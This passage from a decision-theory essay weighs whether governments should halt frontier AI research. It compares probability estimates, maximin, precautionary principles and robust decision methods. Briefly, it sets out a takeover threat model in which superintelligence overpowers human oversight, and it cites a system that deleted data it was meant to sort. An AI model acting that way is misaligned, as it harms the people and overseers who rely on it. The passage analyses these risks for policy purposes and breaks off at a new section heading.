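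Their points about evidence are largely right, but the conclusion depends just as much on that burden of proof. If an estimate of 20% can't be justified, neither can one of 0.01%. In another comment under the essay, a reader asks how its authors can then be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, as they claim. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the commenter asks why governments should not also want policies that help if the risk is high. Research into how models work may meet both requirements, but a moratorium cannot, because it is costly if the risk is negligible.

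### An argument in place of a theory

Supporters of a halt usually rely on a chain of reasoning instead of statistics. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for checking whether decision-makers understand such reasoning well enough to act on it. The method adapts safety cases, the structured arguments that engineers use to show that a plant or an aircraft is safe. It examines whether the argument is coherent, what evidence supports it, whether its simplifications are close enough to the truth, and where it conflicts with outside knowledge. Decision-makers then take tests, such as predicting how the decision would change under different assumptions.

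As a stress test, they applied it to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and to the treaty its authors propose, which would prohibit the development of superintelligence. They broke the book's main claim into four parts:

- Developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques.
- A system built that way would not share human goals.
- It would overpower human oversight.
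- The first lethal failure would be final.

This helps to explain why estimates differ so much. If a person gives each claim a 95% chance of being true, assuming the previous ones are, the chance that all four hold is 81%. At 80% each it is 41%, and at 60% each it is 13%. Moderate differences at each step thus become large differences in p. (The product covers only one route to disaster. Barrett and colleagues note that the book's framing leaves out catastrophes from weaker systems, such as deliberate misuse.)

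They also found that the case for signing the treaty needs two further claims, which the book defends far less fully: that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe, and that governments must enact it now. They suspected that nobody could answer every serious objection to the argument. Deferring to experts is also harder to justify than usual, because nobody has experience with a system that does not exist yet. The trial was only a sketch. It showed that people can set out the argument in a form that others can check, but nobody, including any head of government, took the tests.

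### Choosing without a number

Bayesians usually reply to Kapoor and Narayanan that governments cannot avoid relying on a probability. A government with a break-even probability of 10% acts as if the probability of catastrophe were below 10% when it lets research continue, and above 10% when it orders a halt. Refusing to name a figure leaves that assumption in place and makes it harder for others to criticise. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply from a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, recommends stating beliefs as probabilities alongside other tools, such as scenario planning.

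The reply proves less than its defenders sometimes suggest. A government's choice shows at most which side of the break-even point its estimate is on. It may not show even that, since a government may allow research out of habit or respect for freedom. Savage's theorem also cannot show that someone who rejects his axioms has a probability at all.

Institutions can also reasonably have stricter rules of evidence than individuals. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court, which excludes hearsay even when it would help to find the truth. She disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan about the risk, but fears that looser standards would lead to vaccine bans sooner than to sensible AI laws. Stricter rules also cause delay. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about eighty years before there was anything like a scientific consensus. Cotra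 thinks that waiting for such strong evidence has "a serious chance of getting us killed" with AI, though she hopes that scientists will reach agreement much faster this time.

In a March 2023 blog post, *Existential Risk, AI, and the Inevitable Turn in Human History*, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that nobody can foresee where a technology as important as AI will lead, just as nobody could foresee the effects of the printing press. He considered extinction one distant possibility among many, saw no reason to give it special weight, and favoured going ahead. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that Cowen had moved from "we have no idea what will happen" to "it will be fine", an error he named the safe uncertainty fallacy. Alexander pointed out that if astronomers saw a huge alien spaceship approaching, people would be deeply uncertain about it but would not relax.

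Alexander suggested starting from 50% when we have no information about a statement. That figure depends on how we divide up the possibilities. "Catastrophe or no catastrophe" gives 50%, but "catastrophe, stagnation or flourishing" gives a third, and a list of a hundred futures could give 1%. Cowen's appeal to the many possible futures has the same weakness, since many of those futures might include extinction.

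Alexander also considered a better argument for Cowen's side, that almost nothing has ever come close to wiping out humanity, so the estimate should stay very low without strong evidence to the contrary. But this brings back the problem of the reference class. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes a study in which a "concerned" group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and "skeptics" put it at 0.1%. The concerned group had in mind more intelligent species that had driven less intelligent ones to extinction, while the skeptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow.

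Doubt about one's own reasoning changes the estimate, though not always in the same direction. Suppose an analyst calculates a risk of 0.1% but thinks there is a 10% chance that the analysis is worthless, in which case they would estimate 20%. Their overall estimate should be about 2.1%, twenty-one times the calculated figure. If they had calculated 95%, the same doubt would lower it to 87.5%. Such doubt should therefore make people less confident, whether they are sure AI is safe or sure it is deadly.

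### Ellsberg's urn

The Bayesian reply assumes that a rational person has a single probability for each event. Daniel Ellsberg questioned this in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). In his best-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball, and a winning bet on its colour pays $100.

| | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest) |
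|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1a | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Bet 1b | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Bet 2a | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Bet 2b | $0 | $100 | $100 |

Most people prefer 1a to 1b and 2b to 2a, because they know the odds of 1a and 2b. If they maximised expected utility, the first preference would mean that they thought red more probable than black, and the second would mean the reverse. Within each pair, a yellow ball pays the same under both bets, so by the sure-thing principle it should not affect the choice. Buchak's theory cannot explain these choices either, because it also assumes a single probability for each event.

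Howard Raiffa, a defender of the standard theory, replied that someone who may bet on either black or yellow can toss a coin to decide. Their chance of winning is then exactly a third whatever the urn contains, the same as with red, so the unknown proportion need not worry them. But this requires two bets whose uncertainties cancel out, and humanity has no second bet that would bring an equally good outcome if AI turned out to be catastrophic.

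A moratorium also has unknown odds, so a dislike of unknown odds does not automatically favour one. People have good statistics on cancer and car accidents, which would continue under a moratorium, but none on a decades-long worldwide ban on computing research.

### A range instead of a number

Many philosophers and statisticians would represent beliefs like these with imprecise probabilities, meaning a set or range instead of a single number. Someone about to bet might assign black the whole range from 0 to two thirds. Someone who thinks the evidence on AI supports any probability of catastrophe from 2% to 30% can calculate the expected utility of each option at each probability in that range.

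If the break-even probability is 40%, proceeding is better throughout the range, and if it is 1%, halting is better throughout. In both cases the theory gives a clear answer even though nobody knows p. If the break-even probability is 10%, the theory gives no clear answer, because proceeding has an expected utility of 0.98 at one end of the range and 0.70 at the other, compared with 0.90 for halting. A doctoral researcher whom the AI critic Gary Marcus quoted on his blog recommends settling the break-even probability first, since an estimate of p matters only in relation to a decision.

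Theorists have proposed several rules for the undecided case. One is minimax regret, which picks the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the difference between what an option achieves and what the best option would have achieved. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, by the economists Dominitz and Manski (2026), illustrates the rule with a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating them aggressively without knowing the probability of illness. The doctor's problem has the same structure as the small decision table, with monitoring in place of proceeding and treatment in place of halting. Under minimax regret, the decider should therefore halt if the midpoint of the probability range is above break-even.

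The table below applies this and other rules to two ranges, with break-even at 10%.

| Rule | What the decider does | 2% to 30% | 2% to 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Uses the midpoint as p | Halt (16%) | Proceed (9%) |
| Minimax regret | Minimises the greatest regret | Halt (0.08 against 0.20) | Proceed (0.06 against 0.08) |
| Worst expected utility (Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler) | Judges each option by the least favourable probability | Halt (0.90 against 0.70) | Halt (0.90 against 0.84) |
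| Permissive rule (Isaac Levi) | May choose anything that is best for some probability in the range | Either | Either |
| Inertia (Truman Bewley) | Keeps the status quo unless every probability favours a change | Status quo | Status quo |

Each rule has a drawback. Averaging gives a single probability, but that probability depends on how the decider weights the range. Someone who thinks the probability of catastrophe is as likely to lie between 2% and 4% as between 4% and 8%, and so on up the scale, gets an average of 10.3% for the wider range, which is almost exactly break-even. Minimax regret depends entirely on the ends of the range, so persuading the decider to take one alarming estimate seriously can reverse the recommendation. Judging by the worst probability ignores the possibility that the risk is only 2%. Bewley's rule requires people to agree on what the status quo is, but supporters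 of a halt may say it is a world without superintelligence, while opponents may say it is a world in which research is legal.

Levi's rule is the most faithful to the evidence, but it gives little guidance. Under it, a government could halt research one year and resume it the next without new evidence, losing some of the benefits and still running the risk. The philosopher Adam Elga raised a related objection in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010). Bet A loses $10 if some claim is true and wins $15 if it is false, and bet B does the reverse. Someone whose probability for the claim runs from 10% to 80% may refuse each bet when it is offered, although taking both would guarantee a $5 gain. Defenders can require people to plan ahead when they know which choices they will face, as Pettigrew did for the cautious birdwatcher.

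Lohn would show the uncertainty by using two numbers, belief and plausibility, instead of a single probability. Suppose only three faces of a die are visible, one with a star and two blank. Belief is the strength of the evidence for rolling a star, which is 1/6. Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the evidence against it, which is 4/6. Someone asked for a single probability might say 1/3. Similarly, the concerned group and the sceptics might agree that there is little evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about how much there is against it.

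These measures make disagreements easier to describe, but they do not determine what to do. One of Lohn's examples combines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If both leave the remaining probability unassigned because they are ignorant about it, their combined Belief is 32% and Plausibility is 100%. If both assign it to there being no catastrophe, one standard formula puts both figures at 4.2%. Lohn also suggests calculating a probability by dividing the evidence for catastrophe by the total evidence for and against. With that formula, slight evidence for catastrophe and none against it gives a probability of 100%.

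### Clueless about the long run

A decision-maker who counts future generations needs more than the probability of catastrophe. Cluelessness is philosophers' term for the difficulty of knowing whether an act's distant effects are good or bad on balance. Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds in *Cluelessness* (2016). Helping a stranger across the road, an example of simple cluelessness, slightly changes when people meet and have children, and so perhaps who is alive in a thousand years. Nobody has any reason to think this makes the future better rather than worse, so it seems reasonable to ignore it. She thinks the more serious kind is complex cluelessness, where there are real reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them.

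A moratorium raises the complex kind of cluelessness. It might give researchers time to make superintelligence safe and teach governments to cooperate, but it might also move the work to secretive states and accustom governments to permanent surveillance. Suppose a halt would improve the next century by one unit, while its effect on everything afterwards could be anywhere between a loss of 500 and a gain of 800. The total would then be between −499 and 801, so the effect on the next century, which is the only part people can estimate, makes little difference to it.

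Extinction has a clear long-run effect on humanity, but whether it is worse than what would otherwise happen depends on AI successors and the chance of lasting misery, neither of which anyone can estimate. Cluelessness also arises outside AI. Andreas Mogensen argued in *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021) that someone with imprecise beliefs about the far future might have no reason to prefer a charity that prevents malaria to one that grants the wishes of sick children. Anyone who finds that absurd must either accept sharper estimates than the evidence supports or give distant effects less weight. The problem is smaller on the person-affecting view, though distant effects still matter for people who might live for 1,400 years.

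### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Even a range of probabilities requires a list of things that might happen. Dominitz and Manski add a residual state for everything missing from the list. They give each state a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1, according to how seriously the decider takes it. Unlike probabilities, these weights need not add to one. Nobody can know how good each option would be in the residual state, so the decider only sets limits on how much better one option could be than another.

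Applied to a moratorium, the method works as follows. Let D be the advantage of proceeding in the listed states and w the weight of the residual state. Suppose that in the residual state, halting would be better than proceeding by an amount between a and b, where a negative number means that proceeding would be better. When the decider adds up weighted utilities, they should

- proceed if D is greater than w × b;
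- halt if D is less than w × a;
- accept that there is no verdict if D lies between the two.

If p is 5% and h is 0.9, D is 0.05. With a at −0.2, b at 0.8 and w at 0.05, w × b is 0.04. This is below D, so the decider should proceed despite the unknown. If w is 0.1, the limits are −0.02 and 0.08, and there is no verdict because D lies between them. A decider who believes that surprises from AI would mostly be unpleasant might instead set a at 0.6. With w still at 0.1, w × a is then 0.06, which is above D and so favours halting. Minimax regret always gives an answer, because it compares only the greatest weighted regret of each option.

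Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to choose a weight for the residual state, and w is surely no easier to justify than p. But their method does show what the two sides would have to argue about. Halting research might also have unforeseen consequences, so a supporter of a halt who appeals to unknown dangers must explain why the surprises would be worse if research continued.

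Another approach is to make the list longer, because an analyst who considers only disasters that have already happened will underestimate the total risk. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose that one group regularly write detailed stories of AI disasters and that insurance underwriters then estimate how probable and costly each would be. They borrow the idea from the US terrorism insurance programme, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb on a named street corner in Atlanta.

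Imagination can also lead to overestimates. Carpenter and colleagues examine what happens when a frightened regulator overestimates the probability of a disaster, or the loss it would cause, and wrongly prohibits or delays AI. In their model, the regulator averages the expected loss from each new scenario with those from earlier ones, so an early mistake does the most harm. Suppose the average so far is 6 and the regulator intervenes above 10. A wildly exaggerated estimate of 60 would raise the average to 16.8 if it came fifth, but only to 8.7 if it came twentieth. Carpenter and colleagues also want the storytellers and the underwriters to work separately, so that the underwriters can treat a vivid story sceptically and give it a low probability. If the underwriters are just as frightened, an analyst who ignores imagined disasters may avoid the mistake.

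Averaging scenarios makes sense for an insurer who expects many separate losses. It is less suitable for extinction, because averaging a severe warning with nineteen mild scenarios would lower the estimated risk whether the warning was accurate or exaggerated.

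## Precaution and worst-case rules

Even a range of probabilities needs endpoints, and some people think nobody knows enough about frontier AI to set them. They would call the choice a case of Knightian uncertainty, in which a decider can name the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The term comes from the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished measurable risks from unmeasurable uncertainties. Expected utility theory cannot be applied in such cases, because it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability. People in this position usually turn to rules that consider only how good or bad the outcomes are, or that require precautions before anyone has proved the danger.

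### Three rules and one table

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Minimax regret, which the previous section applied to ranges of probabilities, also works without probabilities. The decider compares each option's greatest regret across the states and chooses the option for which it is smallest.

The precautionary principle is a family of rules. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, distinguishes a weak version, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off precautions, from a strong one, under which people must take serious precautions whenever they cannot rule out serious harm. The UN's 1992 Rio Declaration contains a weak version, limited to cost-effective measures against environmental damage. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, quotes a much stronger version, under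 which people should phase out or significantly restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible way for it to lead to a catastrophe.

To compare the rules, we can add one state to the small decision table. In the new state, AI would go well and prevent a disaster, such as an engineered plague, that would otherwise kill everyone.

| | AI would go well | AI would be catastrophic | AI would go well and prevent another catastrophe |
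|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Halt | h | h | 0 |

The next table gives each rule's recommendation, first without the new state and then with it. The bracketed figures, for halting and then proceeding, are worst outcomes for maximin and greatest regrets for minimax regret.

| Rule | First two states, h = 0.9 | First two states, h = 0.4 | All three states, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Halt (0.9, 0) | Halt (0.4, 0) | Tie (0, 0) |
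| Minimax regret | Halt (0.1, 0.9) | Proceed (0.6, 0.4) | Proceed (1, 0.9) |
| Strong precautionary principle | Halt | Halt | Forbids both |

With only the first two states, maximin favours a halt even if h is 0.01, because the size of the lost benefit does not affect the ranking. But if the halted world can also end in extinction, the worst outcomes are equal and maximin favours neither option. If the decider breaks the tie by comparing the next-worst outcomes, proceeding is better, by 1 to 0.9. If a halt could lead to lasting tyranny that was worse than extinction, maximin would favour proceeding even without a tie-break.

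A pause does no better under maximin, because people build advanced AI once it ends. The worst case is then still extinction, even if the pause has cut the risk from 20% to 1%. Maximin therefore supports a ban that is certain to hold in a world that is otherwise safe, and no actual proposal can offer that.

Minimax regret takes lost benefits into account, so it can favour proceeding where maximin favours a halt. Awkwardly, adding an option can change its recommendation even if the decider rejects that option. With the first two states and h at 0.6, the decider should halt, because the greatest regret is 0.4 for halting and 0.6 for proceeding. Suppose they could also race. Racing is worth 1.3 if AI would go well, because the benefits come sooner, and −0.2 if it would be catastrophic, because extinction comes sooner too. The greatest regret is then 0.7 for halting, 0.6 for proceeding and 0.8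 for racing, so the decider should proceed.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Precautions & nature* that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are incoherent. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* illustrates this with climate change. Emitting greenhouse gases threatens serious harm, but the social and economic changes needed to stop might too, so a rule against every serious threat would forbid both. The weak version avoids this problem because it permits precautions without proof of danger but does not require them, so it settles very little. According to *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous, it would not necessarily rule out even risky research of that kind. Similarly, it would allow a government to halt AI research but would not require it to.

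### Rawls's three conditions

The best-known defence of maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it, and argued that they should reason by maximin. He did not recommend it for ordinary choices. He thought it made sense when three conditions held together:

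- The chooser has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The chooser cares very little about gaining anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a rule for public policy that calls for precautions against the worst case when all three of these conditions hold. He illustrated the reasoning with a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the odds, it would be foolhardy to risk the bullet for an extra $50. Gardiner also required the threat to be realistic, so that the rule doesn't demand precautions against every imaginable disaster.

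Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both met the conditions. Few people would now cite the crops as a looming catastrophe, which suggests that the conditions are easy to apply too broadly. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that the principle captures people's intuitions even in Gardiner's own cases. It draws on the precautions people take in navigation, which are too varied to rank from weak to strong.

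How well AI meets the condition that reliable probabilities are unavailable depends on how far one trusts estimates of extinction risk. Kapoor and Narayanan think no such estimate is good enough for policy, so they should accept that the condition holds. But someone who is confident that the risk is between 1% and 50% has some reliable information, which maximin would ignore.

Rawls's condition is that the rejected options have outcomes people could hardly accept, and maximin is meant to guarantee something better. Extinction is plainly such an outcome, but halting frontier AI research guarantees nothing better if extinction could still follow. Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic might exclude some of those facing a world that halts the research, but an engineered pandemic is hardly more fanciful than an AI takeover.

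The condition about gains is the most disputed. In the decision table, it requires h to be very close to 1. Growiec and Prettner's cautious planner, with h at 0.997, would easily satisfy it, but someone who shares Bostrom's hopes of centuries of extra life, with h at about 0.03, would not. Gardiner could argue that the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising the climate. That kind of argument is harder to make about a permanent ban on AI, which might prevent a cure for cancer. It is easier to make about a halt of a year or two, but the same gamble would remain when the halt ended.

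If the condition does hold, maximin is fairly safe to follow but nearly redundant. Suppose h is 0.99 and the halted world is safe. Expected utility theory then favours a halt whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 1%, so the two rules give different answers only below that level. Even there, someone who wrongly halts gives up at most a hundredth of the difference in value between catastrophe and success. Gardiner's principle is therefore useful mainly to someone who agrees that there is little to gain but cannot say whether the risk is above 1%.

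### Sunstein on unknown probabilities

Sunstein later returned to how regulators should act when they do not know the probabilities, with AI as one of his main examples. He begins with cases in which this ignorance does not matter. Suppose a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should adopt it even if they do not know where in that range the benefits fall. By the same reasoning, they should not ban a technology that costs $500 million and brings benefits between $600 million and $500 billion.

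Break-even analysis fails when the possible harms range from nothing to human extinction and nobody can say how likely they are. Regulators might then consider maximin. Sunstein examines four objections to it, starting with the one he finds weakest.

One objection is that Rawls's conditions make maximin trivial, because anybody would remove a possible catastrophe if it meant giving up almost nothing. Sunstein replies that policy disputes are rarely like that, so the serious question is whether to follow maximin when it requires large sacrifices. He warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety.

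Sunstein thinks economists are mistaken in their long-standing objection that maximin makes sense only for someone with infinite risk aversion. A person who refuses great wealth because of a one-in-a-million chance of disaster is absurdly cautious, but that example includes a probability, and maximin is meant for cases without one. He accepts the objection when the probability has known limits. If regulators know that the chance of disaster is between 0.02% and 0.05%, they should not act as though they knew nothing.

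Sunstein also rejects the view, which he attributes to Savage and the economist Milton Friedman, that Knightian uncertainty does not exist because people's choices always imply probabilities. He observes that one could also work out probabilities from his two Labradors' choices, for instance about cars and strangers, but it does not follow that the dogs know the odds. Likewise, he thinks we cannot use past frequencies or Bayesian reasoning to determine whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

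The objection Sunstein takes most seriously is that complete ignorance of probabilities is rare. Regulators can usually put the chance of catastrophe within a range, such as 2% to 30%. Sunstein largely agrees, but insists that exceptions occur and that we are living with some of them.

His own proposal is to weigh costs and benefits roughly, without probabilities. Regulators should ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option yields anything from −5 to 10 and another anything from −6 to 15. Maximin favours the first, but that is sensible only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a great deal, for instance because it means somebody's death. If the difference is trivial, the second option may be better because its best outcome is higher.

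A government that always followed maximin could also ruin itself. Sunstein imagines a society that faces up to a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and as many hazards that are very bad but not catastrophic, with known probabilities of up to 90%. After paying to eliminate even one of the possible catastrophes, the society might have no money left to deal with a disaster that was almost certain to happen.

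Sunstein concludes that maximin is most reasonable when one option has a much worse worst case, neither option has far greater possible gains, and following the rule does not sacrifice very much. A halt to AI research meets the first condition if the halted world is safe, but by his own account of AI's benefits it does not meet the other two. He still considers strong protective measures reasonable, including measures against AI, when the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and it would be unwise to wait for more evidence. He accepts that people may sometimes take too many. Such measures could be outside testing or tighter security. He does not say that they should include a moratorium, and his test gives more support to precautions that sacrifice less.

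### Maximin or cost-benefit analysis

Tokson (2024), a law professor, is more confident that maximin suits AI. In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, his reply to Kapoor and Narayanan in the online publication Lawfare, he argues that regulators could not have acted on climate change or pandemics either if they had had to wait for precise probabilities. He thinks they should choose the policy with the best worst case when a technology poses more than a trivial risk of catastrophe. He calls the risk from AI substantial because most experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more, though this is barely true at best according to the survey results given earlier.

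Tokson also argues that these estimates have some basis. Experts can draw on games in which computers already beat people, a system that deleted the data it was supposed to sort, and the many species that humans have driven to extinction. They can then estimate the probability of each step towards disaster and multiply the probabilities. This argument helps him against Kapoor and Narayanan but weakens the case for maximin, which is meant for people who cannot make such estimates.

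His example of a suitable law, California's proposed SB 1047, raises another difficulty. The bill would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier models, which might have made extinction less likely but could not have made it impossible. A strict follower of maximin would therefore be indifferent between the bill and no law at all. The argument for such a bill is that it lowers the probability of catastrophe, and an expected utility maximiser can use that argument too.

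*Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022), a working paper published by the Institute for Law & AI, recommends that American agencies use cost-benefit analysis even for existential risks. Phillips-Robins argues that maximin cannot help a government choose among pandemic policies, because none of them rules out a disastrous pandemic. He also notes that AI might cure humanity's worst diseases or destroy humanity, and thinks the precautionary principle cannot determine whether building such systems is riskier than not building them. Limiting the principle to sufficiently plausible threats would not solve the problem, because setting the limit requires probabilities, and an agency that has those might as well use them to compare costs and benefits.

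Another of his examples is a new heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of serious long-term effects that the trials missed. Maximin would require regulators to reject it. This shows that maximin is a bad general rule, but it isn't a counterexample to Rawls, because the drug has large benefits and an estimated probability of harm, and so fails two of Rawls's three conditions.

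Phillips-Robins and Sunstein disagree most directly about Knightian uncertainty. Phillips-Robins considers it an incoherent idea for policymakers because, on the Bayesian view, every choice is a bet on some probability. Sunstein would answer that the probability is still a guess, even if policymakers have to bet on one. A more damaging objection to maximin is that it cannot choose between policies that all leave some risk, because this holds whether or not Knightian uncertainty exists.

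Phillips-Robins asks agencies to explain in words, as well as in numbers, why a policy makes sense, because calculations can go wrong when they multiply tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He argues on statistical grounds that a claim that a policy will save billions of lives is more likely to contain a mistake than a claim that it will save ten, so a sensible analyst discounts it more heavily.

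### Is precaution inconsistent?

The philosopher Martin Peterson made a more fundamental objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He proved two theorems and concluded that no version of the principle can reasonably be applied to decisions that may be fatal. In *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024), Stewart generalised both theorems so that they hold even if the decider cannot say which of two events is more likely or which of two outcomes is better. One of his examples is the choice of whether to slow AI research, because slowing it might help to prevent human extinction or might delay great improvements in the lives of millions.

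The first theorem concerns two requirements:

- Precaution: if one act is more likely than another to be fatal, the decider must not choose it. If both are equally likely to be fatal, the decider may choose either.
- Covariance: if two acts differ only in that one makes a better outcome more likely and a worse outcome less likely, the decider must choose that act.

Suppose a government is comparing two plans for developing AI. The percentages make the example easier to follow, but the theorem requires only that the third state be more likely than the second.

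| | State 1 (10%) | State 2 (30%) | State 3 (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Extinction | Modest progress | Great progress |
| Plan B | Extinction | Great progress | Modest progress |

Both plans have a 10% chance of causing extinction, so under the precaution requirement the government may choose either. But plan A has a 60% chance of great progress and plan B only 30%, so under covariance it must choose A. The two requirements contradict each other.

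Stewart notes that a defender of precaution can avoid the conflict with covariance by dropping the clause about equally dangerous acts. That clause is the less attractive half of the requirement, because hardly anyone who fears extinction thinks that nothing else matters. Without it, a government can satisfy covariance and the rest of the requirement by using the lexical ordering described earlier, in which other outcomes only break ties. Boyer-Kassem and Duchene (2023) develop a model of this kind that includes ordinary expected utility theory as a special case.

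This way of avoiding the conflict does not work for the second theorem, because its version of the precautionary principle has no clause about equally dangerous acts. That version forbids an act that is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to cause an equally bad catastrophe, as long as neither probability is negligible. Peterson showed that it conflicts with the combination of two standard assumptions about preferences and a condition about trade-offs. Under the trade-off condition, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome can always exactly offset a worse balance of survivable ones.

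Stewart replaces the two standard assumptions with a much weaker one, that there is at least one pair of acts for which the more dangerous act is still acceptable. The following plans could be such a pair, if a difference of two percentage points is enough.

| | Extinction | Modest progress | Great progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C | 4% | 90% | 6% |
| Plan D | 6% | 4% | 90% |

The principle forbids plan D, so anyone who considers D even permissible has rejected the principle, at least in this form. The proof exposes an open disagreement about trade-offs more than a hidden inconsistency. Boyer-Kassem had already objected to Peterson that the principle separates fatal from other outcomes precisely because no benefit can make up for a fatal one, so its supporters never accepted the condition about trade-offs. Stewart's version makes that reply harder to defend, because supporters must now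 reject every such trade, however bad the modest outcome and however good the great one. This is much the same as rejecting the continuity axiom.

Peterson has suggested keeping precaution as a rule for forming beliefs rather than for choosing acts. As *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement* explains, people would prefer false alarms to missed dangers and take every expert's view into account. A government that followed this advice might adopt a higher estimate of the risk from AI and then maximise expected utility as usual.

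Stewart proposes a way to combine trade-offs with precaution when the probabilities are imprecise. The decision-maker first applies Levi's permissive rule from the previous section, then chooses the remaining option whose worst expected utility is highest. The first step makes no difference when there are only two options, such as halting and proceeding, but with three or more it can exclude a compromise that has a good worst case if no probability in the range makes it the best choice.

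### Strategies for many futures

Robust decision making, a method from the American research organisation RAND, is meant for deep uncertainty and does not begin by choosing a rule for unknown probabilities. Deep uncertainty is broader than Knight's concept of uncertainty. In the standard definition, which *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) quotes, analysts do not know or cannot agree on how the system works, what the probabilities are or how to value the outcomes. All three are in dispute for a moratorium.

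Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, contrast the method with planning for a single best estimate of the future. Analysts usually work as follows:

1. They list the possible strategies and decide what would count as success.
2. They use a computer model to test each strategy in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures.
3. They search the results for the combinations of conditions under which a strategy fails.
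4. They revise the strategy, often by naming warning signs that would trigger a change of plan, and test it again.

Robust satisficing is the norm of choosing a strategy that does well enough in most futures, even if it is the best in none. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines the philosophical reasons for following it.

The small decision table is enough for a miniature version. Let the probability of catastrophe be 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, and let h be 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, which makes 15 futures. An option does well enough, or passes, if its expected utility is no more than 0.1 below the other option's. Proceeding passes in 12 futures. It fails when the probability is 50% and h is 0.7 or 0.9, and when the probability is 25% and h is 0.9. Halting passes in eight. It fails when h is 0.5 and the probability is 25% or less, and when h is 0.7 and the probability is 10% or less.

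The totals should not determine the choice, because they depend on which futures the analyst included. If we add probabilities of 75% and 90%, proceeding still passes in 12 futures, but halting's total rises to 14 out of 21. Counting futures also treats them as equally likely, which brings back the probabilities that the method was supposed to avoid. The pattern of failures is more informative because it shows a government what it would have to believe for each option to be a serious mistake. Analysts can also use it to look for a third strategy that avoids both kinds of failure.

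Analysts have used the method widely for climate and disaster planning, but hardly at all for frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested, and lists the choice of a decision method among the field's unsolved problems. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends the method to AI companies but does not run a model. It also proposes a public registry in which companies, cloud providers and governments would state in advance how they would respond to particular emergencies. Such a registry could help a government considering a moratorium find out beforehand which companies would stop and under what conditions.

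*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a forum post from 2026, proposes software that would test AI policies in tens of thousands of simulated futures. Its author knew of nobody doing this for AI governance. To illustrate how many futures there are to consider, the post notes that China might blockade or invade Taiwan, the island's chip factories might or might not survive, and the American government might or might not have stockpiled chips.

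People have tried simpler, related methods. At RAND, Girven and colleagues ran 52 two-hour exercises in which officials, researchers and executives responded to one of nine crises involving AI as capable as humans. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing a plausible story in which a proposed policy makes the world better, and reports that many proposals fail this test. These exercises can reveal a weakness in a plan for a halt, such as a missing legal power, but a few stories cannot show how a halt compares with continued research across the whole range of disputed assumptions.

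Concern for robustness need not lead to a moratorium. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare measures that would prevent strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, and they explicitly do not propose to restrict its pace. A supporter of a halt could reply that no preparation would help if the first superintelligence killed everyone. To test that reply, analysts would have to model both such futures and those in which a halt fails.

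## Pausing to learn

A government could halt frontier AI research this year, resume it in five years, and know more about the danger by then. Standard decision theory can handle such a series of choices, but the analysis begins with a result that seems to count against any halt. A rational agent should never turn down free information, and research is how people find out whether AI is dangerous.

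### Why anyone would refuse free information

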